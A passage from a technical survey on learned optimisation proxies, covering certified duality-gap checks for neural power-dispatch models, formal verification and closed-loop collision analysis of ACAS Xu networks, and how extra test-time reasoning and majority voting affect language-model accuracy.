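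They wrote the network and its repair layer as constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that computes max(0, z), and ran Gurobi with a six-hour limit. If this exact search finishes, it proves that the case it found is the worst. They also ran a faster gradient search, which starts from a demand, changes it to increase the loss and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Like the trained opponents in Go, this search finds bad cases without proving that there are no worse ones.

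| Buses | Variation in grid-wide demand | Largest loss, gradient search | Largest loss, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | ±20% | $1,528 | $3,837 (proven worst) |
| 118 | ±20% | $6,049 | $69,109 (proven worst) |
| 300 | ±5% | $572,166 | $651,164 (proven worst) |
| 1,354 | ±20% | $571,253 | $359,722 (unfinished) |

On the 300-bus grid, the gradient search took 49 seconds to find a loss close to the true maximum, while the exact search took almost three hours to prove that maximum. On the 118-bus grid, the gradient search found less than a tenth of the true maximum. Neither method established the maximum for the 1,354-bus grid. Starting the exact search from the gradient result raised the largest known loss to $578,732, but the best proven upper limit was $236 million, about 400 times as much.

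The study gives losses in dollars, so the table cannot be converted directly into percentages. Much of the loss probably comes from penalties for overloaded lines, since a small error in a generator's output can push a line past its capacity.

Klamkin and colleagues object to using such searches to decide whether a network is fit for use, because the search takes a lot of computation and may reject a network over one demand pattern that never occurs. They propose instead to detect bad answers as they occur, which requires a way to bound the error without knowing the optimum.

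### A lower bound from a predicted price

Linear-programming duality provides that bound. In the two-generator example, a dispatch costs 20A + 50B, where A and B are the two outputs. Choose any price λ per megawatt-hour. Because A + B = 150, the cost also equals

150λ + (20 − λ)A + (50 − λ)B.

With λ = 49, this is 7,350 − 29A + B. A cannot exceed 100 and B cannot fall below zero, so any feasible dispatch costs at least $7,350 − $2,900 = $4,450. The calculation did not use the optimal dispatch.

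Now suppose a network predicts the dispatch A = 99 and B = 51, which costs $4,530. The optimum must lie between 4,450 and 4,530, so the network's dispatch costs at most $80 too much. Other prices give other bounds:

| Price λ | Lower bound on the cost | Certified gap of the $4,530 dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $4,000 | 13.3% |
| 49 | $4,450 | 1.8% |
| 49.8 | $4,490 | 0.9% |
| 50 | $4,500 | 0.7% |
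| 55 | $4,250 | 6.6% |

Every price gives a valid bound, so a second network can predict the price without invalidating the guarantee. A bad prediction only loosens the bound. With a tolerance of 1 per cent and the price of 49, the system would reject a dispatch whose true gap is 0.7 per cent and call the solver unnecessarily. But it would never accept a dispatch whose true gap exceeds the tolerance, whatever the price.

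For a linear program, the best lower bound always equals the optimal cost. Here λ = 50, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour, gives that bound. So if the predicted dispatch and the predicted λ are both accurate enough, the gap between the dispatch's cost and the lower bound will always be small enough to show that both predictions are near-optimal.

On a full grid, the second network predicts one price for the balance between supply and demand and another for each line. A formula then fills in the remaining dual variables, just as the example set A to its maximum and B to its minimum, so the bound is always valid. Van Hentenryck describes tests on a version of the problem with strict line limits, in which the predicted bounds fell short of the optimum by 0.23 to 0.50 per cent on average. In the worst of 5,000 test instances on the 1,354-bus grid, the bound fell short by 13.8 per cent,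 so even a perfect dispatch would fail a 1 per cent test on that instance.

### The hybrid solver

Klamkin and colleagues combined the two networks with an exact solver. For each demand, their system does the following:

1. Predict a dispatch and repair it.
2. Predict the prices and compute the lower bound.
3. Subtract the bound from the cost of the dispatch, and divide the result by the bound.
4. If this certified gap is within the user's tolerance, return the dispatch.
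5. Otherwise, run the exact solver and return its answer.

The user sets the tolerance, and it holds for every instance, including those unlike the training data. The lower bound is never greater than the optimal cost, so dividing by it never understates the percentage gap. The cost includes the penalties for overloaded lines, so an accepted dispatch cannot have a large overload.

The two networks were trained together to minimise the average certified gap. This needed no solved examples, so every round of training could use 20,480 new demands. A second version of the training loss excluded gaps below 1 per cent, so that training focused on the instances that would trigger a call to the solver.

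The test set had 240,000 dispatches, enough for 10,000 simulated days at hourly intervals. The baseline was the HiGHS solver with its simplex method, timed as if 24 processors shared the work perfectly. The networks ran on one Nvidia H200 graphics processor. The baseline was strong because it added a line's limit to the problem only after a trial solution had exceeded it. This made it about 250 times faster than a common alternative formulation on the largest grid, 9241_pegase, a benchmark based on the European transmission system. The table gives speed-ups for the networks trained with the 1 per cent target.

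| Buses | Solver alone | Networks alone | Speed-up, 0.5% tolerance | Speed-up, 1% tolerance | Speed-up, 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

The choice of training target matters most at tolerances below 1 per cent. Networks trained on the ordinary gap were slower on all three grids at a tolerance of 1 per cent, but at 0.5 per cent they reached speed-ups of 168, 109 and 82 times.

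### How fallbacks limit the speed-up

Let φ be the fraction of the solver's work that remains because the system rejects some predictions, and let r be the networks' running time divided by the solver's. The speed-up is

1/(φ + r).

If the system sends 1 per cent of instances to the solver, and they are as hard as average, the speed-up cannot exceed 100, even if the networks take no time. On the largest grid, where r is 0.0009, the speed-up would be 92. If 10 per cent of instances went to the solver, it would be below 10. These figures are lower if the instances sent to the solver are harder than average.

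Klamkin and colleagues report speed-ups but not fallback rates, though the running times imply how much work the solver did. The solver alone took 711.2 seconds, so a speed-up of 925 means that the whole batch took 0.77 seconds. The networks used 0.64 seconds, which left 0.13 for the solver. That is about 0.02 per cent of its original work, or about 40 average instances out of 240,000. At the 2 per cent tolerance, the speed-up matches the maximum that the networks' running time allows, 711.2/0.64 = 1,111, so the system can hardly have used the solver. At 0.5 per cent, by the same calculation, the solver did about 1.5 per cent of its original work on the largest grid and more than half on the smallest.

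These rates apply to test demands from the same distribution as the training demands. If unusual weather raised the fallback rate to 5 per cent, the speed-up would fall below 20-fold, but every answer would still be within the tolerance.

Training for the largest grid took 70 minutes, enough time for the solver to complete about six batches, or 1.4 million dispatches. The earlier figures from Van Hentenryck imply a break-even point of about 1,400 dispatches for the same grid. That version of the problem included reserves, and its baseline was Gurobi on a single processor thread, which took a second per instance. The strength of the baseline therefore changes the break-even point by a factor of about a thousand.

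Warm starting is more cautious because the optimisation solver still runs on every instance. Klamkin and colleagues cite speed-ups of 2 to 25 times from earlier work. The hybrid solver is much faster because it skips the optimisation solver on nearly every instance, but its answers can have a gap of up to the chosen tolerance. The comparison is loose because the cited warm-starting studies deal with alternating-current power flow, a harder problem.

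### Alternating-current power flow

Transmission grids mostly carry alternating current (AC). The linear model leaves out much of the physics of AC, including differences in voltage between buses. In the AC model, the power flowing between two buses depends on the product of their voltages and on the cosine and sine of the angle between them. These equations make AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest safe operating point, non-convex.

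A lower bound is still possible. Van Hentenryck describes the usual method, which replaces the AC problem with a convex approximation and trains a network to predict that approximation's dual solution. If the approximation is a relaxation, meaning that it permits every feasible AC answer and possibly others, its optimum cannot be higher than the true one but may be lower. Suppose the true optimum is $1,000 and the relaxation's is $980. Even perfect predictions would then leave a certified gap of 2 per cent, and a system with a 1 per cent tolerance would send every such instance to the solver. The solver may not close the gap either, because it can stop at a local optimum.

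*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) focuses on constraint violations rather than cost. It compares two designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses. A "power network" predicts the generators' settings, and a conventional power-flow solver then computes the rest of the grid's state. This guarantees that the physics is right but limits the speed-up over full optimisation to 40–140 times. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give all the flows. Its speed-up is 6,780 to 60,397 times, but the demand implied by its voltages does not exactly match the real demand.

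The power network also can't be fully verified, because the verification software can't trace calculations through the iterative power-flow solver. The software can check the generators' outputs and voltages but not the line flows. It can check everything for the voltage network.

To reduce the worst-case violations, Giraud and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. The penalty increases with a guaranteed upper bound on the violations for all demands between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. They computed this bound by bound propagation, which works out the possible range of each layer's outputs from the range of its inputs. After training, they certified the networks with a slower, more precise verifier. The table shows the voltage network's violations of the voltage limits, as multiples of the nominal voltage.

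| Buses | Certified limit, ordinary training | Certified limit, new training | Largest in 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Largest in 5,000 tests, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 793 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Giraud and colleagues describe the overall improvement as one to two orders of magnitude. The reduction in the voltage limit ranges from 3.5-fold on the 118-bus grid to about 150-fold on the largest grid. The verifier proved that the new network never exceeds a line-flow limit on the 57-bus grid.

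The new training lowers the limit that the verifier can prove on the network's worst voltage violation, but the network's actual behaviour may not have improved as much. For the 793-bus grid, the true worst violation was between 0.01 and 53 times the nominal voltage with ordinary training, and between 0.05 and 0.35 times with the new training. Because these ranges overlap, they do not establish that the true worst case fell. The limit of 53 mostly reflects how loose the verifier's estimates were when it ran out of time, and does not mean that some demand would produce a violation that large. Even a violation of 0.35 would be unacceptable on a real grid, where voltages normally stay within a few hundredths of their nominal value, and the researchers acknowledge that the limit may need to come down further before widespread use.

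The new training also had drawbacks. On the largest grid it took 28 hours instead of 20, and the match between implied and real demand at individual buses fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power, the part that does useful work. Small voltage errors can cause large errors in other quantities. On a line with very low impedance, a voltage error of 0.01 can produce a current error of about 50, both measured as multiples of their reference values.

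### Smaller networks

Verification takes longer for larger networks, so it helps to know how large a network needs to be. In *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026) trained a very small network with two hidden layers until it stopped improving. They then added ten units to each hidden layer and trained it again, repeating this until the extra units no longer helped.

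On the 118-bus grid, the process stopped at 50 units per layer. The resulting network had a mean cost gap of 0.05 per cent, compared with 0.55 per cent for a network with 472 units per layer trained with the same squared-error loss. The smaller network had about one fifteenth as many parameters. It was also trained in several rounds, so its size may not explain all of the improvement.

A wide network trained on absolute instead of squared errors had a larger cost gap than the small network, at 1.14 per cent, but its average violation of the operating limits was smaller, at 0.0015 against 0.031. Khandelwal and colleagues removed these violations by setting each output that exceeded a limit to that limit, which raised the small network's gap only to 0.07 per cent. The small network's answers still broke the power-balance equations by 0.04 on average, in the grid's reference units. Its cost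 gap therefore compares a feasible solution with one that does not quite meet demand, which can make the network's answer look cheaper than it would be if it met demand in full.

Khandelwal and colleagues argue that such small networks would make formal verification practical, but they did not run a verifier. An exact verifier may have to consider two cases for each unit that computes max(0, z). In the worst case, that gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for a network with 100 such units and 2⁹⁴⁴ for one with 944. Both are too many to check one by one, so the benefit of the smaller network depends on how many combinations the verifier can rule out together.

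## Aircraft collision avoidance: verifying networks that replace a lookup table

Large networks are hard to verify, so researchers have developed many verification methods on small ones. One of the most popular test cases is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises a drone which way to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close.

The context has seven parts: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The answer is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone does not need to turn. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The system chooses again every second.

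### From a table to 45 networks

The drone does not run a solver in flight. The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. Collisions have a high cost and unnecessary alerts a low one. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the end of the encounter and computes, for each state s and advisory a,

cost(s, a) = immediate cost + expected lowest cost from the next state.

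A table stores these costs. In flight, the system finds the stored state nearest to the current one and chooses the advisory with the lowest cost. Like explicit MPC, the table is already a form of amortization.

The difficulty with the lookup table is its size. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate table for each previous advisory, each with nearly 90 million states and 944 MB of data, for a total of 4.7 GB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a lower figure of more than 2 GB, which was still a concern for certified aircraft hardware.

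Researchers therefore trained networks to predict the five costs. They used nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation and trained one network for each combination of time and previous advisory. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The 45 networks together take up less than 3 MB.

Speed was a minor consideration. Boniol and colleagues measured average times of 0.12 milliseconds for a table lookup and 0.0016 milliseconds for a network on a desktop computer, both far below the one second between decisions.

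The networks are an early prototype. According to Boniol and colleagues, the operational logic is stored in certified tables. They compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks gave the same advisory in 92 to 99 per cent of the states where the table advises no turn, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it advises one. An overall average can hide this difference. If 95 per cent of states needed no turn, a network with agreement rates of 98 and 57 per cent would match the table 96 per cent of the time. The comparison also counts a weak left turn in place of a strong one as a disagreement, so not every disagreement is dangerous.

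### Proving a property of a network

A typical property for ACAS Xu is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A formal verifier either finds an input that breaks the property or proves that none exists.

The hidden units compute max(0, z), a function known as a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A very small network shows the difficulty this creates:

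y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

The output y is always zero. Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, computes the range of each unit separately. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so this method puts y between −1 and 1. These bounds are valid but too loose to prove even that y is below 0.1, because the method ignores that both units have the same input.

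Splitting the region at x = 0 gives the exact answer. When x is negative, both units output 0, so y = 0. When x is positive, both units output x, so y = x − x = 0. Here the verifier has to keep track of the formula x − x, since interval arithmetic alone would again give −1 to 1. Splitting makes the network linear in each part, so the verifier can use linear programming.

In the worst case, a verifier has to split on every unit, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations for an ACAS Xu network.

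Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case efficiently would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

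1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result for each clause is 1 if any of its statements is true and 0 if none is. The results for n clauses add up to n only if the puzzle is solved. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network's output can reach n could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. This is the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify.

### Reluplex and the ten properties

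Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids splitting where it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If a unit's output doesn't match its input, Reluplex adjusts one of them and continues the search. It splits on a unit only after five such repairs. It also tightens the bounds on each variable as it goes, and when these fix the sign of a unit's input, it drops the other case. After splitting on about 10 per cent of the units, it could often settle the rest this way.

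Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the networks. With a limit of four hours per question, Gurobi solved three and timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

They then tested ten properties that a collision avoidance system should have. The times in the table are totals over the networks for which Reluplex finished.

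| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead (two situations) | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
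| 5. "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | proved | 83 hours |
| 7. Never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 hours |

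For Property 1, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. The counterexample to Property 8 was a real compression error, because the network's advisory differed from the lookup table's.

The size of the input region also affects how long a proof takes. In one test, Katz and colleagues checked whether the advisory stayed the same when each input changed by up to a fixed limit. For one starting point, the proof took six seconds with a limit of 0.01 and four hours with a limit of 0.1.

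### Verification in 2026

The best verifiers now combine better bounds with splitting. Instead of a fixed range, they bound each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (1 + x)/2 and never below αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the small network, using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

y ≤ (1 + x)/2 − αx.

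With α = ½, the right-hand side is ½ for every x. By symmetry, y is at least −½, so the range is half as wide as with interval arithmetic. The verifier adjusts the slopes with gradient steps to get the tightest bounds it can. These bounds prove that y is below 0.6. To prove that y is below 0.1, the verifier splits the region and computes new bounds for each part. It discards any part where the bounds prove the property, which can rule out a huge number of combinations at once.

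*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses this method and solved 94 per cent of the problems, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 92 per cent.

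A baseline program that searched for counterexamples and propagated bounds, but never split, found 1,007 counterexamples and only 544 proofs. Splitting therefore seems to matter mostly for proofs, although the baseline ran on only 17 of the 24 sets of problems.

The competition still includes 186 ACAS Xu problems, now with a limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove Property 1. The largest network entered, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But network size alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is, because the range of inputs also matters. Some VGGNet-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, while ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distances, angles and speeds.

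The 94 per cent also depends on which problems the contributors chose. One contributor ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it failed to finish 5 per cent of them overall and 14 per cent for one of the classifiers. Training for provable robustness also lowered accuracy. The most accurate of the six classified 85 per cent of images correctly, but the verifier could prove only 60 per cent of its answers correct under small changes to the pixels.

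### When rounding defeats a proof

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but an aircraft computer rounds. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, with x between 0 and 1.

In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum in the brackets always rounds to 16,777,216, so y is always 0 and the proven property is false. Networks do not usually have such extreme weights, but someone could insert them deliberately. Smaller rounding errors can also change the result when an output is very close to the limit.

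The verifier, Reluplex, also makes rounding errors. It checked its accumulated error after every 5,000 main steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one verifier could prove a property while another found a "counterexample" to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points, but the organisers do not use it to reject another verifier's proof.

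Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require each verifier to produce a proof that other software can check.

### Why correct advisories can still cause a collision

Verifying the ten properties with perfect arithmetic would still not prove that the drone avoids collisions, because each property concerns a single output of a network. Property 3 requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, but a turn in the wrong direction also satisfies it. Whether a turn helps depends on how both aircraft move and on what the networks advise over the following minute.

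Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They searched backwards from collisions, as follows:

1. Take all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation. Divide them into small cells by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for each possible advisory.
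3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states where the networks really give that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.
5. If the search reaches that distance, replay the encounter forwards with the original networks and no rounding.

If tracing backward from every cell eventually leaves no earlier states, the version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe. Otherwise, Bak and Tran refine the grid until they either prove this version safe or find a collision in the original system.

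They assumed, in the drone's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. Any collision under these conditions comes from the advisories and not from sensor noise or a delayed response.

With about 1.27 million cells, the search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one example, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The drone flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second. The networks advise no turn for the first seven seconds. They then advise right turns for 54 seconds, turning the drone almost 90 degrees into the intruder's path, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart. If the drone had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, based on the published starting positions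 and speeds.

In another collision, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second. Near the end, its direction from the drone shifted slightly, from one side of directly behind to the other. This made the network's input jump from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. They tested only the networks, so their results do not show whether the original table would have caused the same collisions.

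### A limited proof of safety

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The search then covered 3.7 million cells in 32 minutes and proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe. For speeds between 950 and 1,000, they found a collision in the original system.

The proof checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

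They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each type of encounter. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, all 100 batches together produced about seven, so a single batch would probably have produced none. In the same-altitude simulations, the drone never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

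### Checking every input on a grid

Rounding the inputs before they reach the network also makes single outputs easy to verify, since the network can then receive only a finite number of inputs. The verifier runs the network on each one and checks the advisory. This works for any type of network, and if the test uses the same software and hardware as the aircraft, it includes the rounding errors that invalidate other proofs.

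The five ACAS Xu tables together contain about 450 million states. At the desktop speed Boniol and colleagues measured, one processor could run the networks on all of them in about 12 minutes.

Checking every grid point soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, as with the grids of training states in model predictive control. With ten inputs and 40 values for each, the same processor would need more than 500 years. The proof also applies only if the aircraft rounds its inputs in flight, and this rounding usually makes the controller slightly worse. A coarser grid takes less time to check but ignores larger differences between situations.

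### Compressing the table without errors

Boniol and colleagues avoid approximation by storing the table's advisories as binary decision diagrams. A decision diagram finds an answer by testing one bit of the input at a time. Suppose the rule is to turn if y is 1 and at least one of x and z is 1. A full table for three bits has eight entries. A diagram that tests y first can stop if y is 0, which covers four of the entries. Otherwise it tests x, and then z only if x is 0.

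An ACAS Xu state takes 30 bits to encode. Large regions of neighbouring states have the same advisory, so many parts of the diagram are identical and can share storage. Boniol and colleagues numbered the states so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit, which makes identical parts more common. The order of the tests also affects the diagram's size. For the table used after a strong right turn, a better order reduced the diagram from about 902,000 nodes to 484,000.

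| Representation | Size for each previous advisory | Same advisory as the table |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 944 MB | always |
| Nine networks | 0.5 MB | 57–70% of the states that need a turn, in the networks tested |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | always |

The diagrams are 340 to 520 times smaller than the tables, but this comparison favours the diagrams because the tables also store the cost of every advisory. A table that stored only the best advisory, at one byte per state, would take about 90 MB, or 32 to 50 times the size of the diagrams.

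The diagrams were also faster than the networks, averaging 0.45 microseconds versus 1.58 on the desktop computer and 7 versus 514 on a small embedded board.

Because the diagrams leave out the costs, they work only with a single intruder. When several are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the costs for all of them before it chooses an advisory. Storing the costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

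### Deciding what to prove

Decision diagrams make it easy to check a property of the table itself. The software intersects the set of states the property covers with the set of states where the advisory would violate it. If the intersection is empty, the property holds.

Boniol and colleagues used this method to check the ten properties from *Reluplex* on all five tables. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 held for every table, but Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each failed for at least two. These failures do not directly contradict the earlier proofs, because Properties 1 and 2 were originally about costs, which the diagrams do not contain, and Katz and colleagues had checked Properties 5 to 10 on only one network each. Property 8 held for the table, as expected, since its failure in the network was a compression error.

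When the table breaks a property, either the table or the property could be wrong. This question had already come up with Property 2, which was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and further review found this behaviour acceptable. A network that copied the table perfectly would also copy any mistakes in it. Satisfying every written property would not rule out errors either, since the network might still differ from the table where the table is right.

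No advisory can guarantee that the drone will avoid a faster intruder that tries to hit it, so the specification has to state which encounters the system must survive, including how the intruder may move and how quickly the drone responds. The usual measure of collision risk compares the number of near-collisions in simulations with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the example of the drone that turned right.

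### Backup logic and certification

Designers can also keep the network and add a monitor that switches to a more trustworthy controller when the network may be wrong. Boniol and colleagues describe a version for ACAS Xu called a Safety Net. The designers find the regions where the network is unreliable and store the original table entries for them, which the system then uses there instead of the network.

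This works because the designers can compare the network with the table in advance. Many other applications have no such reference, so the monitor must detect bad outputs another way, such as by the certified gap for a power dispatch. The backup also has to respond in time, and the system can be no safer than the backup wherever it takes over, so a Safety Net will not prevent a collision if the table steers the drone into it.

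The stored entries also take up much of the memory that the network was supposed to save. The Safety Net described by Boniol and colleagues needs at least 65 MB, even with one of the table's inputs fixed. The decision diagrams for all five previous advisories need about 12 MB and never disagree with the table, so neither the networks nor the backup is needed for encounters with a single intruder.

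Certification is another obstacle for networks. Developers tested earlier versions of the collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that such testing cannot rule out faults between the tested inputs of a continuous network. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed to the verification competition a network that predicts when aircraft parts will wear out. Discussing this network, the company says that certification authorities will approve safety-critical machine learning only if developers use high-assurance methods to design and verify it. It also considers tests of a network's correctness and robustness crucial for showing that it has no unintended functions, and cites a 2023 report on formal methods that it wrote with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

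## Language models: answering directly, reasoning first, and distilling the reasoning

The ACAS Xu networks choose among five advisories, so engineers could compare their outputs with a table. A language model can return any text, and most questions people ask it have no table of correct answers. It can also reach an answer in several ways, some closer to a lookup and others closer to a search.

A language model is a network that reads text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. It writes an answer one token at a time, running the network once per token. The context is the user's prompt, the answer is the finished text, and the objective measures how correct or useful that text is.

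A direct answer is amortized. A model that answers a hard multiplication immediately has only a few forward passes to find the number, and it relies on what training stored in its weights. Sampling a hundred answers and returning one that passes a test is per-query optimisation, like best-of-N selection in continuous control.

Writing out reasoning before answering falls between amortized inference and per-query optimisation. The model can make thousands of passes through the network, and a later step can correct an earlier one. But the same trained network produces every step, and usually nothing scores the steps along the way. Unlike gradient descent on a suitable convex problem, written reasoning has no proof that each step moves closer to the right answer.

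### What extra computation per query buys

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic comparison of independent attempts, repeated revision of one attempt, and search guided by a second network that scored each step of a solution. It tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Revision suited easier problems, where the first attempt is often nearly right. Harder problems may need a different approach, which favours independent attempts or search.

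Choosing the method according to the problem's difficulty matched best-of-N selection with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per problem.

They also gave a small model extra computation per query and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered without any extra, keeping total computation equal. The small model could outperform the larger one on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra attempts helped very little, and using a larger model was more effective. The larger model also became the better choice on hard problems as the expected number of queries increased, which is consistent with the break-even formula.

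Developers now train models to reason at length and let users set how much reasoning a model does. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 problems, rates each model at each reasoning setting on a common scale of ability. Between the low and high settings, Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 units and GPT-5.4 gained 0.62, gains comparable to the difference between two frontier models. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the setting above high added only 0.012, well within the measurement error. The step from low to medium helped most on spatial problems and least on following constraints.

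The gains from longer reasoning can be small on everyday work. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests questions about office documents, GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1 and 59.8 per cent at all four depths of its Thinking mode, although the heavy setting used about twice as much computation as the light one. The Pro-Extended mode took 6.8 times as long as the light setting and scored four percentage points higher. Across 19 models, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy levelled off early on easier mathematics problems, but only with much more computation on hard mathematics and science questions.

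More reasoning can also lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with budgets between 500 and 16,000 tokens. With 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2 and 24.8 per cent of the problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so a small fall could be due to chance, but LePlanner also got worse when it ran for more refinements than it was trained with.

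### Exact checkers and majority votes

The value of extra samples depends on how the system chooses among them. For a formal proof, a program such as Lean checks every step against the rules of logic. The system can then sample any number of proofs and return only a valid one, however unreliable the model is. The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that this statement matches the original question.

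Most questions have no exact checker. A common substitute is to sample several answers and return the most frequent one. Suppose a model gives only two different answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and its samples are independent. The table shows how often the system returns the right answer.

| Chance that one sample is right | Exact checker, 11 samples | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
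|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.996% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 99.6% | 25% | 2% |

In the second row, a larger vote is more reliably wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error for this two-answer case. If a single sample is right with probability ρ, the chance that m votes miss the answer the model favours is at most

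exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

which shrinks quickly as m grows. The other error is that the model favours the wrong answer. More votes do not reduce it, and in general nobody can detect it without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026) measures this on a task without an exact checker, organising scattered information into a hierarchy. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a majority vote over three runs used three times the compute and changed the score by only 0.5 points. Using the reference answer to choose the best run for each task added 4.5 points, so the samples included better answers that majority voting mostly failed to select. Higher reasoning effort changed the score by −1.0 point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

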